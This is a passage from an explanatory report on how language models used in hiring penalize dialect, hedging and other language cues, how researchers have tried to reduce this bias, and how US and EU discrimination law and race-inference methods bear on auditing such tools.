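The strongest evidence that models respond to language itself concerns African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues adapted an old method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. They showed language models tweets with the same meaning in AAVE and standard American English, then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with particular adjectives.

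Abdullah and Orji (2026) summarise findings on how language models respond to African American Vernacular English (AAVE) in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*. Most of the models associated AAVE with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt stated the writer's race, the associations were more favourable. Larger models did no better. Training on human feedback, the usual way of making a chatbot behave acceptably, widened the gap between the stereotypes models expressed when race was stated and those they expressed in response to AAVE. The models also suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in AAVE.

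Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 more recent models directly whether a person was hireable. He rewrote 15 short self-introductions in standard English using nine documented features of AAVE, such as dropping "is" and using "ain't". Each model answered yes or no many times. All 19 models answered yes less often for the AAVE versions. The average gap was 30.5 percentage points, and it was statistically significant in 14 models. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, called the writer hireable 81% of the time in standard English and 54% of the time in AAVE.

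The same models treated names differently from dialect. In Törnberg's separate test of names, all 19 were slightly *more* likely to call a person with a Black name hireable, by 3 points on average, though the gap was not significant in any single model. He suggests the contrast exists because developers have trained models to avoid bias that auditors can easily see, but the experiment did not examine how the models were trained. Whatever the reason, an employer can't use a test that finds no bias on names as evidence about dialect.

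Two features of Törnberg's design probably make the 30-point gap larger than an employer would see. The introductions mentioned no job and included very little about the person, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." A model judging hireability from two such sentences has little to consider except style, whereas a résumé would also give it qualifications. The models also received the texts in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects, so they could compare the two.

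Language models seem to show more dialect bias when they compare texts side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with a dialect version and a standard version, for traits such as intelligence and rudeness on a scale from 1 to 5. When the models rated each tweet separately, they gave the standard versions better ratings on nearly every trait, mostly by small or moderate amounts. When they saw both versions together, the gaps generally grew. For DeepSeek-V3 they grew by 52% on average, measured in standard deviations. Some other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase. Employers who ask a model to rank a shortlist are also asking it to compare candidates side by side, although rating tweets for personality traits differs from assessing job applications.

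Listeners associate AAVE with a race and also regard it as less prestigious than standard English. Abdullah and Orji tried to separate these effects by adding Nigerian Standard English, which is used in schools and offices, and Nigerian Pidgin, a widely spoken vernacular that people often disparage as broken English. Ten models judged the speakers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. They associated both AAVE and Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and the adjectives for Pidgin were the most negative overall. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English when the speaker was a possible tenant and worse when the relationship was more personal. Prestige therefore accounts for part of the penalty, and race or nationality seems to account for another part that depends on the setting. The study tested housing decisions, but screening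 a tenant on paper is fairly close to screening a job applicant.

### A large penalty and a small group gap

A penalty on dialect speakers may barely show up in a comparison of groups. Suppose a screening program selects 50% of applicants who write in standard English and 30% of equally qualified applicants who write in a dialect. Thirty percent of group B and 2% of group A use the dialect.

| | Group A | Group B |
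|---|---|---|
| Share who use the dialect | 2% | 30% |
| Selection rate, dialect users | 30% | 30% |
| Selection rate, everyone else | 50% | 50% |
| **Selection rate, whole group** | 49.6% | 44.0% |

The impact ratio is 44.0/49.6 = 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. But every dialect user's chance of selection has fallen by 20 percentage points, and their selection rate is 0.6 times everyone else's. If each group has 1,000 applicants, 60 people in group B and 4 in group A lose their places because of the penalty.

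Writing $\delta$ for the penalty and $q$ for the share of a group that uses the dialect, the gap between the groups is

$$\text{gap} = \delta\,(q_B - q_A) = 0.20 \times 0.28 = 0.056.$$

This program would fail the four-fifths rule only if more than half of group B used the dialect, or if the penalty exceeded 35 points, leaving dialect users with less than a 15% chance. A significance test would probably detect the gap with 1,000 applicants in each group, but not with 100.

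An auditor who suspected that the program penalized the dialect could compare its users with everyone else directly, or give the program matched pairs. A matched-pair test measures $\delta$ without any data on job performance, so the selective labels problem does not affect it. But it does not measure $q$, and an auditor needs both values to work out how much the penalty contributes to a gap between groups. In written applications $q$ may be low, because many people who speak a dialect at home switch to standard English. It would probably be higher in transcripts of recorded interviews.

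### Hedging

The same formula applies to hedging, the use of softening phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote a confident and a hedged answer to each of 100 interview questions, mostly for software engineers. Seven models, most of them small, rated the answers from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that the candidate met the requirements. Each model rated 20 simulated interviews in each style, with ten randomly chosen questions per interview.

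Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, a drop of about 20% that took the average candidate from just above the requirements to below them. (The paper's abstract gives 25.6% because it divides by the lower score.) Every model scored confident answers higher, by about 0.4 points for a small DeepSeek model and up to 1.3 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Kharchenko and colleagues treat hedging as a marker of gender, citing a study in which women in job interviews used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. That is a difference of fewer than two hedges in 1,000 words, and the experiment compared much more extreme styles. The sample answers in the paper hedge about once every 17 words, or 60 times per 1,000, while the confident versions hardly hedge at all. If the penalty rises in proportion to the number of hedges, the average difference between women and men would cost women

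$$0.67 \times \frac{1.8}{60} \approx 0.02 \text{ points}$$

on the five-point scale. The estimate hardly changes if the model instead applies the full penalty to any answer that contains a hedge. Assuming that hedges occur at random, the difference is then at most about 0.02 points, whatever the length of the answers.

A difference of 0.02 in interview scores could still keep some women from getting a job. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 and the pass mark were at the average, it would lower women's pass rate by about 2 percentage points. The effect also depends on which hedges a model penalizes. Women used more verbs such as "think" and "believe" (11.0 per 1,000 words, against 7.0 for men), while men used slightly more adverbs such as "probably" and words like "might". A model that penalized only the verbs would lower women's scores by about 0.04 points, while one that penalized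 only "probably" and "might" would lower men's scores more than women's.

On these figures, hedging is therefore a weak proxy for sex, and the 0.67-point penalty mostly affects people of either sex who hedge a lot. Missing articles could be a stronger proxy for national origin, because native English speakers rarely leave out "the" and "a", while many speakers of Slavic languages and Korean do. Kharchenko and colleagues also tested missing articles and found a statistically significant difference in four of the seven models. They report only how unlikely each result was to arise by chance, not how many points were lost for missing articles. Even a modest penalty could create a noticeable gap between the groups, because it would affect far more people in one than in the other.

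### The employer's own words

Language can also affect a score through the job advertisement. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) gave six small models a candidate's profile and an advertisement, and had them rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to the candidate. The profiles were identical apart from the stated sex or race.

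When the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85. When it used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. The researchers describe competitive wording as a penalty for women because the change was significant for women and not for men, but that does not show that the two changes differ from each other. The scores are equally consistent with near-equality under competitive wording and an advantage for women under cooperative wording. The two sets of advertisements also had different job titles, but the change for women was almost as large (0.69 points) when the models received only the description.

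For race, one version of each advertisement welcomed applicants from all backgrounds, and another asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". The researchers also had the models play job seekers of each race and rate their interest in the job.

| Stated race | Recruiter's score, inclusive wording | Recruiter's score, "cultural fit" wording | Fall in recruiter's score | Fall in job seeker's interest |
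|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 | 1.08 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 | 1.25 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| Not stated | – | – | – | 0.73 |

When the wording changed from inclusive to "cultural fit" language, scores fell furthest for Black candidates, who had started with the highest average. White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings. The "cultural fit" language mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive language had given every other group. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge this when they call the inclusive result an overcorrection.

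The last row of the table shows the job-seeker task repeated without stating a race. Interest fell by 0.73 points, almost the same as for White personas. For Black personas, it fell by a further 0.87 points, more than half of their total fall. For Asian and Hispanic personas, the wording alone accounted for most of the fall. Every persona read the same advertisements, so the differences between groups must have come from stating a race. An employer could prevent these differences by not telling the model anyone's race, provided the model did not infer it from something else. The experiment did not test whether a name or a dialect would have the same effect.

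### Whether the pairs are really equal

A matched-pair test of dialect is reliable only to the extent that the paired texts differ in nothing else, and the two main designs have opposite weaknesses. Kondapally and colleagues used real AAVE tweets and paid workers to translate them into standard English, so the standard versions might be tidier or clearer than the originals. Törnberg started with standard English and added AAVE features by rule, which keeps the content the same but can produce sentences that no speaker would write. If models scored text lower just because it had been altered, the first design would have favoured AAVE and the second standard English. Both studies found a preference for standard English, so it is hard to dismiss the penalty for AAVE as an accident of translation, though its size remains uncertain.

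The hedging pairs are less convincing. Asked about handling several tasks, the confident candidate says that she uses task management tools, sets priorities and allocates time. The hedged candidate says that she tries to prioritise by urgency and impact while keeping track of deadlines. The first answer names a method that the second leaves out. The models' feedback mentioned a lack of detail for 90% of the hedged interviews and 80% of the confident ones. Kharchenko and colleagues take these similar figures as evidence that the content was equal, but small omissions like this one could also explain the 10-point difference.

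A hedge can also change an answer's meaning. Kharchenko and colleagues wanted models to treat "learned about your recent expansion" and "believe I saw something about a recent expansion" as equally good, but a human interviewer would reasonably suspect that the second candidate had done less reading. The researchers argue, citing earlier research, that women hedge more even when they are equally confident and expert, so a hedge often reflects habit rather than doubt. It can reflect either, and an employer can't tell which from a particular applicant's answer alone.

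Names have a similar problem, since they suggest class and nationality as well as race. Keita and colleagues tested whether models could identify an applicant's background from the résumés in their study. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly at least 98% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. So comparisons with the White version were often between an applicant whose background the model could identify and one whose background it couldn't.

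### Whether style is part of the job

An employer may say that style is a qualification even when two texts have identical content. Törnberg's largest gap was in professional tone, which models were 77 points less likely to attribute to the AAVE versions. He sees no linguistic basis for this, because AAVE follows rules as strict as those of standard English. But the ratings may accurately reflect that most offices expect standard English in formal writing. As with fluency, meeting that expectation matters in some jobs, such as those that involve writing letters to customers, and not in others.

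This defence is limited, because an applicant who introduces herself in a dialect may also be able to write a formal letter, and the employer can find out by asking for one. It also can't justify the other judgements that models made from the same texts. On average, they were 18 points less likely to call the AAVE writers intelligent and 15 points less likely to call them self-disciplined. On each trait, 16 of the 19 models showed a gap in this direction.

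Hedging is harder to judge, because confidence may help in some jobs and overconfidence may do damage in others. An unsure engineer who says "I think this will hold" is more useful than an equally unsure one who says "This will hold." An employer could check whether people who hedged in interviews later did worse work, though supervisors' ratings of that work may reflect the same preference for confident speech.

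### Prompts, retraining and rewriting

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to be fair. Kharchenko and colleagues told their models to judge the substance and not the hedging, which reduced the average gap by 11% but widened the gap in two of the seven models. Adding worked examples and asking for an explanation brought the reduction to 23%. Gerszberg and colleagues told models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, or to give reasons, and neither instruction reliably reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models hire 15% to 40% fewer people of either sex.

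According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the task included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer that tests its prompt on bare résumés and then adds a page about company culture therefore can't assume that the test results still apply.

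Retraining has more effect on the cue it targets. Kharchenko and colleagues trained models to give the two versions of an answer the same score and reported that the gap fell by 66%, from 0.67 to 0.23 points. The 0.23 figure leaves out two models they lacked the resources to train, one of which had by far the largest gap. For the five models they did train, the average gap fell from 0.55 to 0.23, or 59%. Their training objective doesn't reward telling good answers from bad ones, so a model could satisfy it by giving everyone the same score. An employer using this method would need to check separately that better answers still scored higher.

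Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to give each tweet in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) the rating it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between AAVE and standard English ratings narrowed for half of the 12 traits and widened for several others. When it rated the two versions side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. A fairness prompt sometimes worked better than the training, but its results varied more from run to run.

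An employer could instead leave the model unchanged and rewrite every application in one plain style before scoring it. Matched pairs can test this directly, because if the rewriting works, the two versions of an answer should come out nearly the same and receive the same score. However, the rewriting program might add or remove substance, such as by turning "I helped with the launch" into "I led the launch" or dropping a hedge that conveyed honest doubt. Rewriting would also remove evidence of writing skill, so employers would have to assess that skill in some other way for jobs that involve writing.

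### Editing the model from inside

The last approach changes the model's internal processing of a text. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, and some directions in the space of those numbers track attributes such as gender. Parasurama and Sedoc tried to remove gender from an earlier type of representation, which assigns a fixed list of numbers to each word. They found that general-purpose methods of this kind did not hide applicants' gender effectively.

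Karvonen and Marks had more success with modern models. They found the directions in a model's internal activity that tracked race and gender, and neutralised them as the model ran. Gaps in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5, even with the realistic context in which the prompts had failed, and the models lost little general ability. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses a model through a commercial service can't normally apply it. Abdullah and Orji describe other recent work that fits this result, in which researchers found strong demographic preferences in the hidden layers of ten models. Safety training had suppressed those preferences in the output but had not removed them.

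Neutralising race in a model would not necessarily remove a dialect penalty. The edit should help if the model marks down AAVE because it infers that the writer is Black, but the penalty could survive even with race fully removed if the model has learned that such writing is informal or uneducated. The results for Nigerian Standard English suggest that models make both kinds of association. An employer that edits its model this way would still need to test it with matched pairs in each dialect its applicants are likely to use.

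## What discrimination law asks employers to measure, and what data it lets them hold

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, prohibits two kinds of discrimination. Fairness metrics serve as evidence of one or the other, but American law does not require a hiring score to have equal selection rates, equal error rates or calibration.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

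Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can do this openly, by subtracting points from women's scores, or through a proxy, by rejecting certain postcodes to keep out Black applicants. The nearest statistical test is a matched-pair test. But a claim usually depends on intent, and a language model may score Black names lower without anyone intending it. It is unsettled whether an employer that knowingly keeps using such a model has the necessary intent.

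An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised this in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes the three steps of a claim today. First, the applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative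 with less impact.

Each step involves a different measurement. The first compares selection rates, so a departure from demographic parity can start a case but can't decide it. The second concerns whether the score predicts performance. The third compares the procedure with others the employer could have used. In the hypothetical pool, a rejected applicant from group B could cite the impact ratio of 0.76 at the first step. If the employer knew the figures, it could answer that its rule selects 80% of qualified applicants and only 20% of unqualified ones. In practice it would offer a validation study, which might correlate scores with performance among existing employees or show that the test samples the work itself.

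The four-fifths rule is a guideline for deciding which employers to investigate, but it does not define discrimination. The EEOC acknowledges that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Two Supreme Court cases show how far the legal outcome can differ from the result of the four-fifths test.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned promotion exams that the city of New Haven gave its firefighters. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed but only 6 of 19 Black candidates did, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court agreed that the figures were enough for the first step of such a claim, but it found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative. It held that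 the city had committed disparate treatment by discarding the results because of race.

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) was nearly the reverse. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted Black candidates at about 1.7 times the white rate overall. The Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects individuals and promoting other Black candidates did not help those who had failed. An employer whose later interviews make up for a skewed screening program may therefore avoid an EEOC investigation and still lose in court.

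### Why employers can't use a different cut-off for each group

In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, gave many of them a general aptitude test and reported each score as a percentile among test-takers of the same race. Ranking people within their own group equalises selection rates. Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bans using different cut-offs, adjusting scores or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests because of a characteristic that Title VII protects.

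That rules out the group-specific corrections for equalised odds and equality of opportunity. Congress did not define "employment related tests", so an employer might argue that a résumé score isn't one. Even if that argument succeeded, holding one race to a different threshold would still be disparate treatment.

An employer can still change the procedure for everyone, but this is less precise than setting a threshold for each group. Suppose an employer using the earlier score from 1 to 5 wants to select at least 80% of the qualified people in each group. With thresholds of 3 for group A and 2 for group B, it makes 540 mistakes and selects 1,020 people. A threshold of 2 for everyone also meets the target, with true positive rates of 95% in group A and 80% in group B, but the employer then makes 615 mistakes and needs places for 1,245 people. If it has fewer places, its remaining option is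 a better assessment.

The ban does not mention age or disability. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age discrimination law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones, so a lower threshold for applicants over 40 would not violate that law.

Lawyers disagree about how far an employer may consider group results while designing a test. The *Ricci* majority said that Title VII does not prevent an employer from considering, in advance, how to give everyone a fair opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel is much stricter, and treats even race-neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, an employer that compares two equally accurate models and picks the one with the better impact ratio could be liable to the group disadvantaged by the choice. Yet under the third step of a disparate-impact claim,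 an employer is liable for refusing the less harmful of two equally effective procedures. The Office's opinion keeps that step, so an employer that follows the opinion has little guidance on which model to choose.

### When accent and dialect are protected

Title VII does not mention language, but courts treat accent discrimination as a form of national origin discrimination. They have generally allowed an employer to reject someone for an accent only if it materially interferes with doing the job. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), a Filipino immigrant had the highest score of several hundred people on a written test for a clerk's job. The city turned him down after interviewers found his accent hard to understand. He sued and lost because the clerk had to deal with the public, often over the phone. A scoring program that marks down accented speech for warehouse work would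 be much harder to defend. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC plans to withdraw its guidance on national origin discrimination, but that would not change the statute.

A dialect such as African American Vernacular English is protected only through race, and the protection is less certain. An employer that uses dialect to exclude Black applicants commits disparate treatment. Discrimination is harder to prove if the employer has no such purpose. In 2016, an appeals court held that an employer did not intentionally discriminate by race when it refused to hire a Black woman unless she cut off her dreadlocks, because people can change their hair. An employer could argue the same about dialect, since many speakers switch to standard English at work.

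A disparate impact claim avoids that objection but requires a gap between groups. In the earlier example, a program that cut dialect users' chance of selection by 20 percentage points had an impact ratio of 0.89 by race. An applicant would have to show that this gap was statistically significant, which would require a large sample. If the applicant succeeded, the employer would have to show that formal style matters in that job.

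### Federal enforcement since April 2025

The US government has largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC no longer investigates disparate-impact complaints.

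On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, because they allow liability based on effects alone and so push employers toward racial balancing. Its opinion would make claims harder to win at all three steps. Applicants would first have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap. Employers would then need to show only that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and SAT scores would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. Finally, applicants would have to identify an alternative that works just as well and costs no more.

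The concern about quotas is serious. Matching selection rates is the easiest way for an employer to avoid a claim, and the example of careless selection showed that an employer can do it very badly. The first proposed change is harder to reconcile with the statute. The 1991 Act requires the employer to persuade the court that a practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour comes close to reversing that. It would also protect many weak proxies, since an employer could easily say that standard English is "helpful" in almost any job. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, describes the established test as aimed at *unjustified* harm (NWLC, 2026), and an employer with a sound validation study already had a defence.

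The opinion binds the EEOC but not the courts. It does not amend Title VII or end private claims or claims under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Other agencies have acted on it, including OPM, which manages the federal workforce. OPM removed the 1978 guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that selection be job-related. National Law Review reports that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Other agencies could still apply them.

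### City and state rules

New York City requires the most specific measurements. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. These ratios compare groups' selection rates if the tool selects people, or the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample if it gives scores.

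The ratio at the median can be a poor guide to the ratio when an employer shortlists only a few people. In the calibrated example with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, 60% of group A and 40% of group B score above the median, so the audited ratio would be 0.67. If an employer selects only people who score 0.9, it takes 40% of group A and 10% of group B, a ratio of 0.25. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish either figure and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

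Auditors leave applicants whose group is unknown out of the ratios and report how many there were. Under the city's guidance, they may not fill the gaps by inferring people's race or sex. Leaving these applicants out can distort the ratios if they are selected at an unusually high or low rate. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants in group B don't state their group, and the rule selects only 40 of them. The auditor then counts 340 selections among the other 700, or 49%, and reports a ratio of 0.97 instead of the true 0.76.

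The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but few employers have had reason to fear it. The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the city relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. People who called the city's helpline to complain often reached the wrong office. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

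State rules differ in what they ask of employers:

| State | Main rule for automated hiring |
|---|---|
| California | Since October 2025, regulations apply state discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Testing for bias, or failing to, can count as evidence. |
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. They must tell applicants when they use AI. |
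| Colorado | A narrower law, due to take effect in January 2027, replaced the state's 2024 AI act. It relies on notices, explanations and human review instead of a general duty to prevent discrimination. |
| Connecticut | Since October 2026, employers may not use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills. |

California's regulations define a proxy statistically, as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, so the term includes useful features such as the certificate in the earlier example. The regulations also warn that tools that analyse tone of voice may discriminate by race or national origin. Illinois's rule names only one proxy, which makes it easy to enforce but allows models to use others. Connecticut's rule probably changes less than it seems to, because employers were already liable for discrimination when they delegated hiring to someone else.

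### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case about hiring software is against a vendor, Workday, whose software employers use to receive and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts his allegation that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. He says one rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His résumé listed his 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so it carried strong proxies for race, sex and age without stating any of them.

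In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she made no finding about how the software treats anyone. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40, who could join the age claim as a "collective". HR Dive reports that she later held that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. In July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately.

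On 22 June 2026, she ruled on which claims the plaintiffs could add. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed claims under California law, even for people who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from California. She also allowed a disability claim based on proxies. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. The judge dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and struck out a theory about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

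Workday denies the claims. It told HR Dive that its customers control their own hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if that is accurate, the technology could still have a disparate impact or rely on proxies for protected traits.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify separate nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of the collective's members, because each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It says that 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from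 both groups. That comparison is weak evidence about bias, because most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing, and selection rates could still have differed by age.

Workday's more damaging argument is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age at all, because the records the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. Without ages, nobody can calculate the selection rates that the first step requires. These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

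### European Union

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination in much the same way. An employer discriminates indirectly if an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The equality directives contain no four-fifths rule.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, which it classes as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, document the system and make human oversight possible. Employers must assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about its use. The Act does not require developers or employers to meet a particular fairness metric. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called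 the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Checking for racial bias requires data on people's race, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive, along with religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so an employer can compare men with women much more easily than ethnic groups. The AI Act makes a limited exception that lets a developer process sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must restrict access to the data, pseudonymise it where possible, keep it from other parties, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected. The amendment extends the exception to employers that use the systems, but it doesn't require employers to use the data or applicants to supply it.

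### Why the group column is empty

American employers usually ask about race and sex on a separate form that applicants may leave blank. The 1978 guidelines told employers to keep such records, and federal contractors had to ask applicants for this information where possible. A final rule listed by the Federal Register (2026) removed the contractors' duties in August, after the president had revoked the order they were based on. According to DLA Piper's *US federal*, contractors also had to stop using the standard form on disability by 21 September 2026. Employers seldom ask applicants' age, partly because the question could later look like evidence of discrimination.

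The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the annual reports in which large employers count their workers by race and sex. These reports cover employees, not applicants, so they do not show selection rates, but they give employers a reason to collect the information.

Vendors often have no right to the data even when it exists. In *Mobley*, a magistrate judge refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday's contract says the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs then approached employers, some of whom told them to ask Workday (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

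The same order allowed Workday to keep its bias-testing data confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to arrange their testing the same way. This confidentiality may encourage companies to test, since an unfavourable result is less likely to be used against them. It may also prevent applicants, customers and researchers from seeing the best measurements of a hiring tool.

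## Measuring disparity when applicants' groups are not recorded

An employer that has not recorded applicants' races usually still has their names and addresses, which both indicate something about race. American regulators have long used this information to check lenders, because most lenders are not allowed to require borrowers to state their race. An auditor of a hiring score can try the same approach, except in New York City's mandatory audits, which exclude inferred data. The resulting impact ratio looks like any other, but the same data may be consistent with very different ratios.

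### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from a census table that gives the racial make-up of the people with each surname, and then adjusts for where the applicant lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set out the formula, which is easiest to read as odds. For a person with surname $n$ who lives in area $z$, the odds of belonging to group B and not group A are

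$$\frac{P(A=b \mid n, z)}{P(A=a \mid n, z)} = \frac{P(A=b \mid n)}{P(A=a \mid n)} \times \frac{P(z \mid A=b)}{P(z \mid A=a)}.$$

Here $P(z \mid A=b)$ is the share of all members of group B who live in the area. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A. Her neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 members of group B and 1 in every 10,000 members of group A. Her surname gives odds of 3 to 7 that she belongs to group B. Her address doubles those odds to 6 to 7, a 46% chance. A later version of the method uses the first name in the same way, as another multiplier.

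Multiplying is valid only if surname and address are independent within each group, so that knowing a Black person's surname gives no further information about where she lives. Xin and colleagues note that this assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other. Another problem in hiring is that the census describes residents, not applicants. The people in a neighbourhood who apply for a nursing job may have a different racial mix from the neighbourhood as a whole.

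The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates US lenders, used BISG in a car-loan case against Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million. Researchers who tried the method on mortgage records, which do include race, found that it tended to exaggerate disparities.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has other objections to inference in recruitment. Its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* describes how some recruitment tools estimated candidates' gender and ethnicity from their applications or just their names. The ICO judged these estimates too inaccurate to monitor bias, and found that providers often made them without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. It told those providers to collect accurate information instead (ICO, 2024).

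### Assigning groups or weighting by probability

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out where the exaggeration comes from. Suppose 2,000 applicants fall into two cells, each made up of people with the same surname and address probabilities:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Members of group B | 800 | 200 |
| Members of group A | 200 | 800 |
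| Selected | 400 | 500 |

The auditor knows these totals but not which group each person belongs to. One option is to assign each person to the more likely group. Everyone in cell 1 then counts as group B, with a selection rate of 40%, and everyone in cell 2 counts as group A, with a rate of 50%. The impact ratio is 0.80, which just passes the four-fifths rule.

The other option is to *weight* applicants by their probability of belonging to each group, so an applicant in cell 1 counts as 0.8 of a group B member and 0.2 of a group A member. Group B's estimated rate is then $(0.8 \times 400 + 0.2 \times 500)/1{,}000 = 42\%$ and group A's is 48%, which gives a ratio of 0.875.

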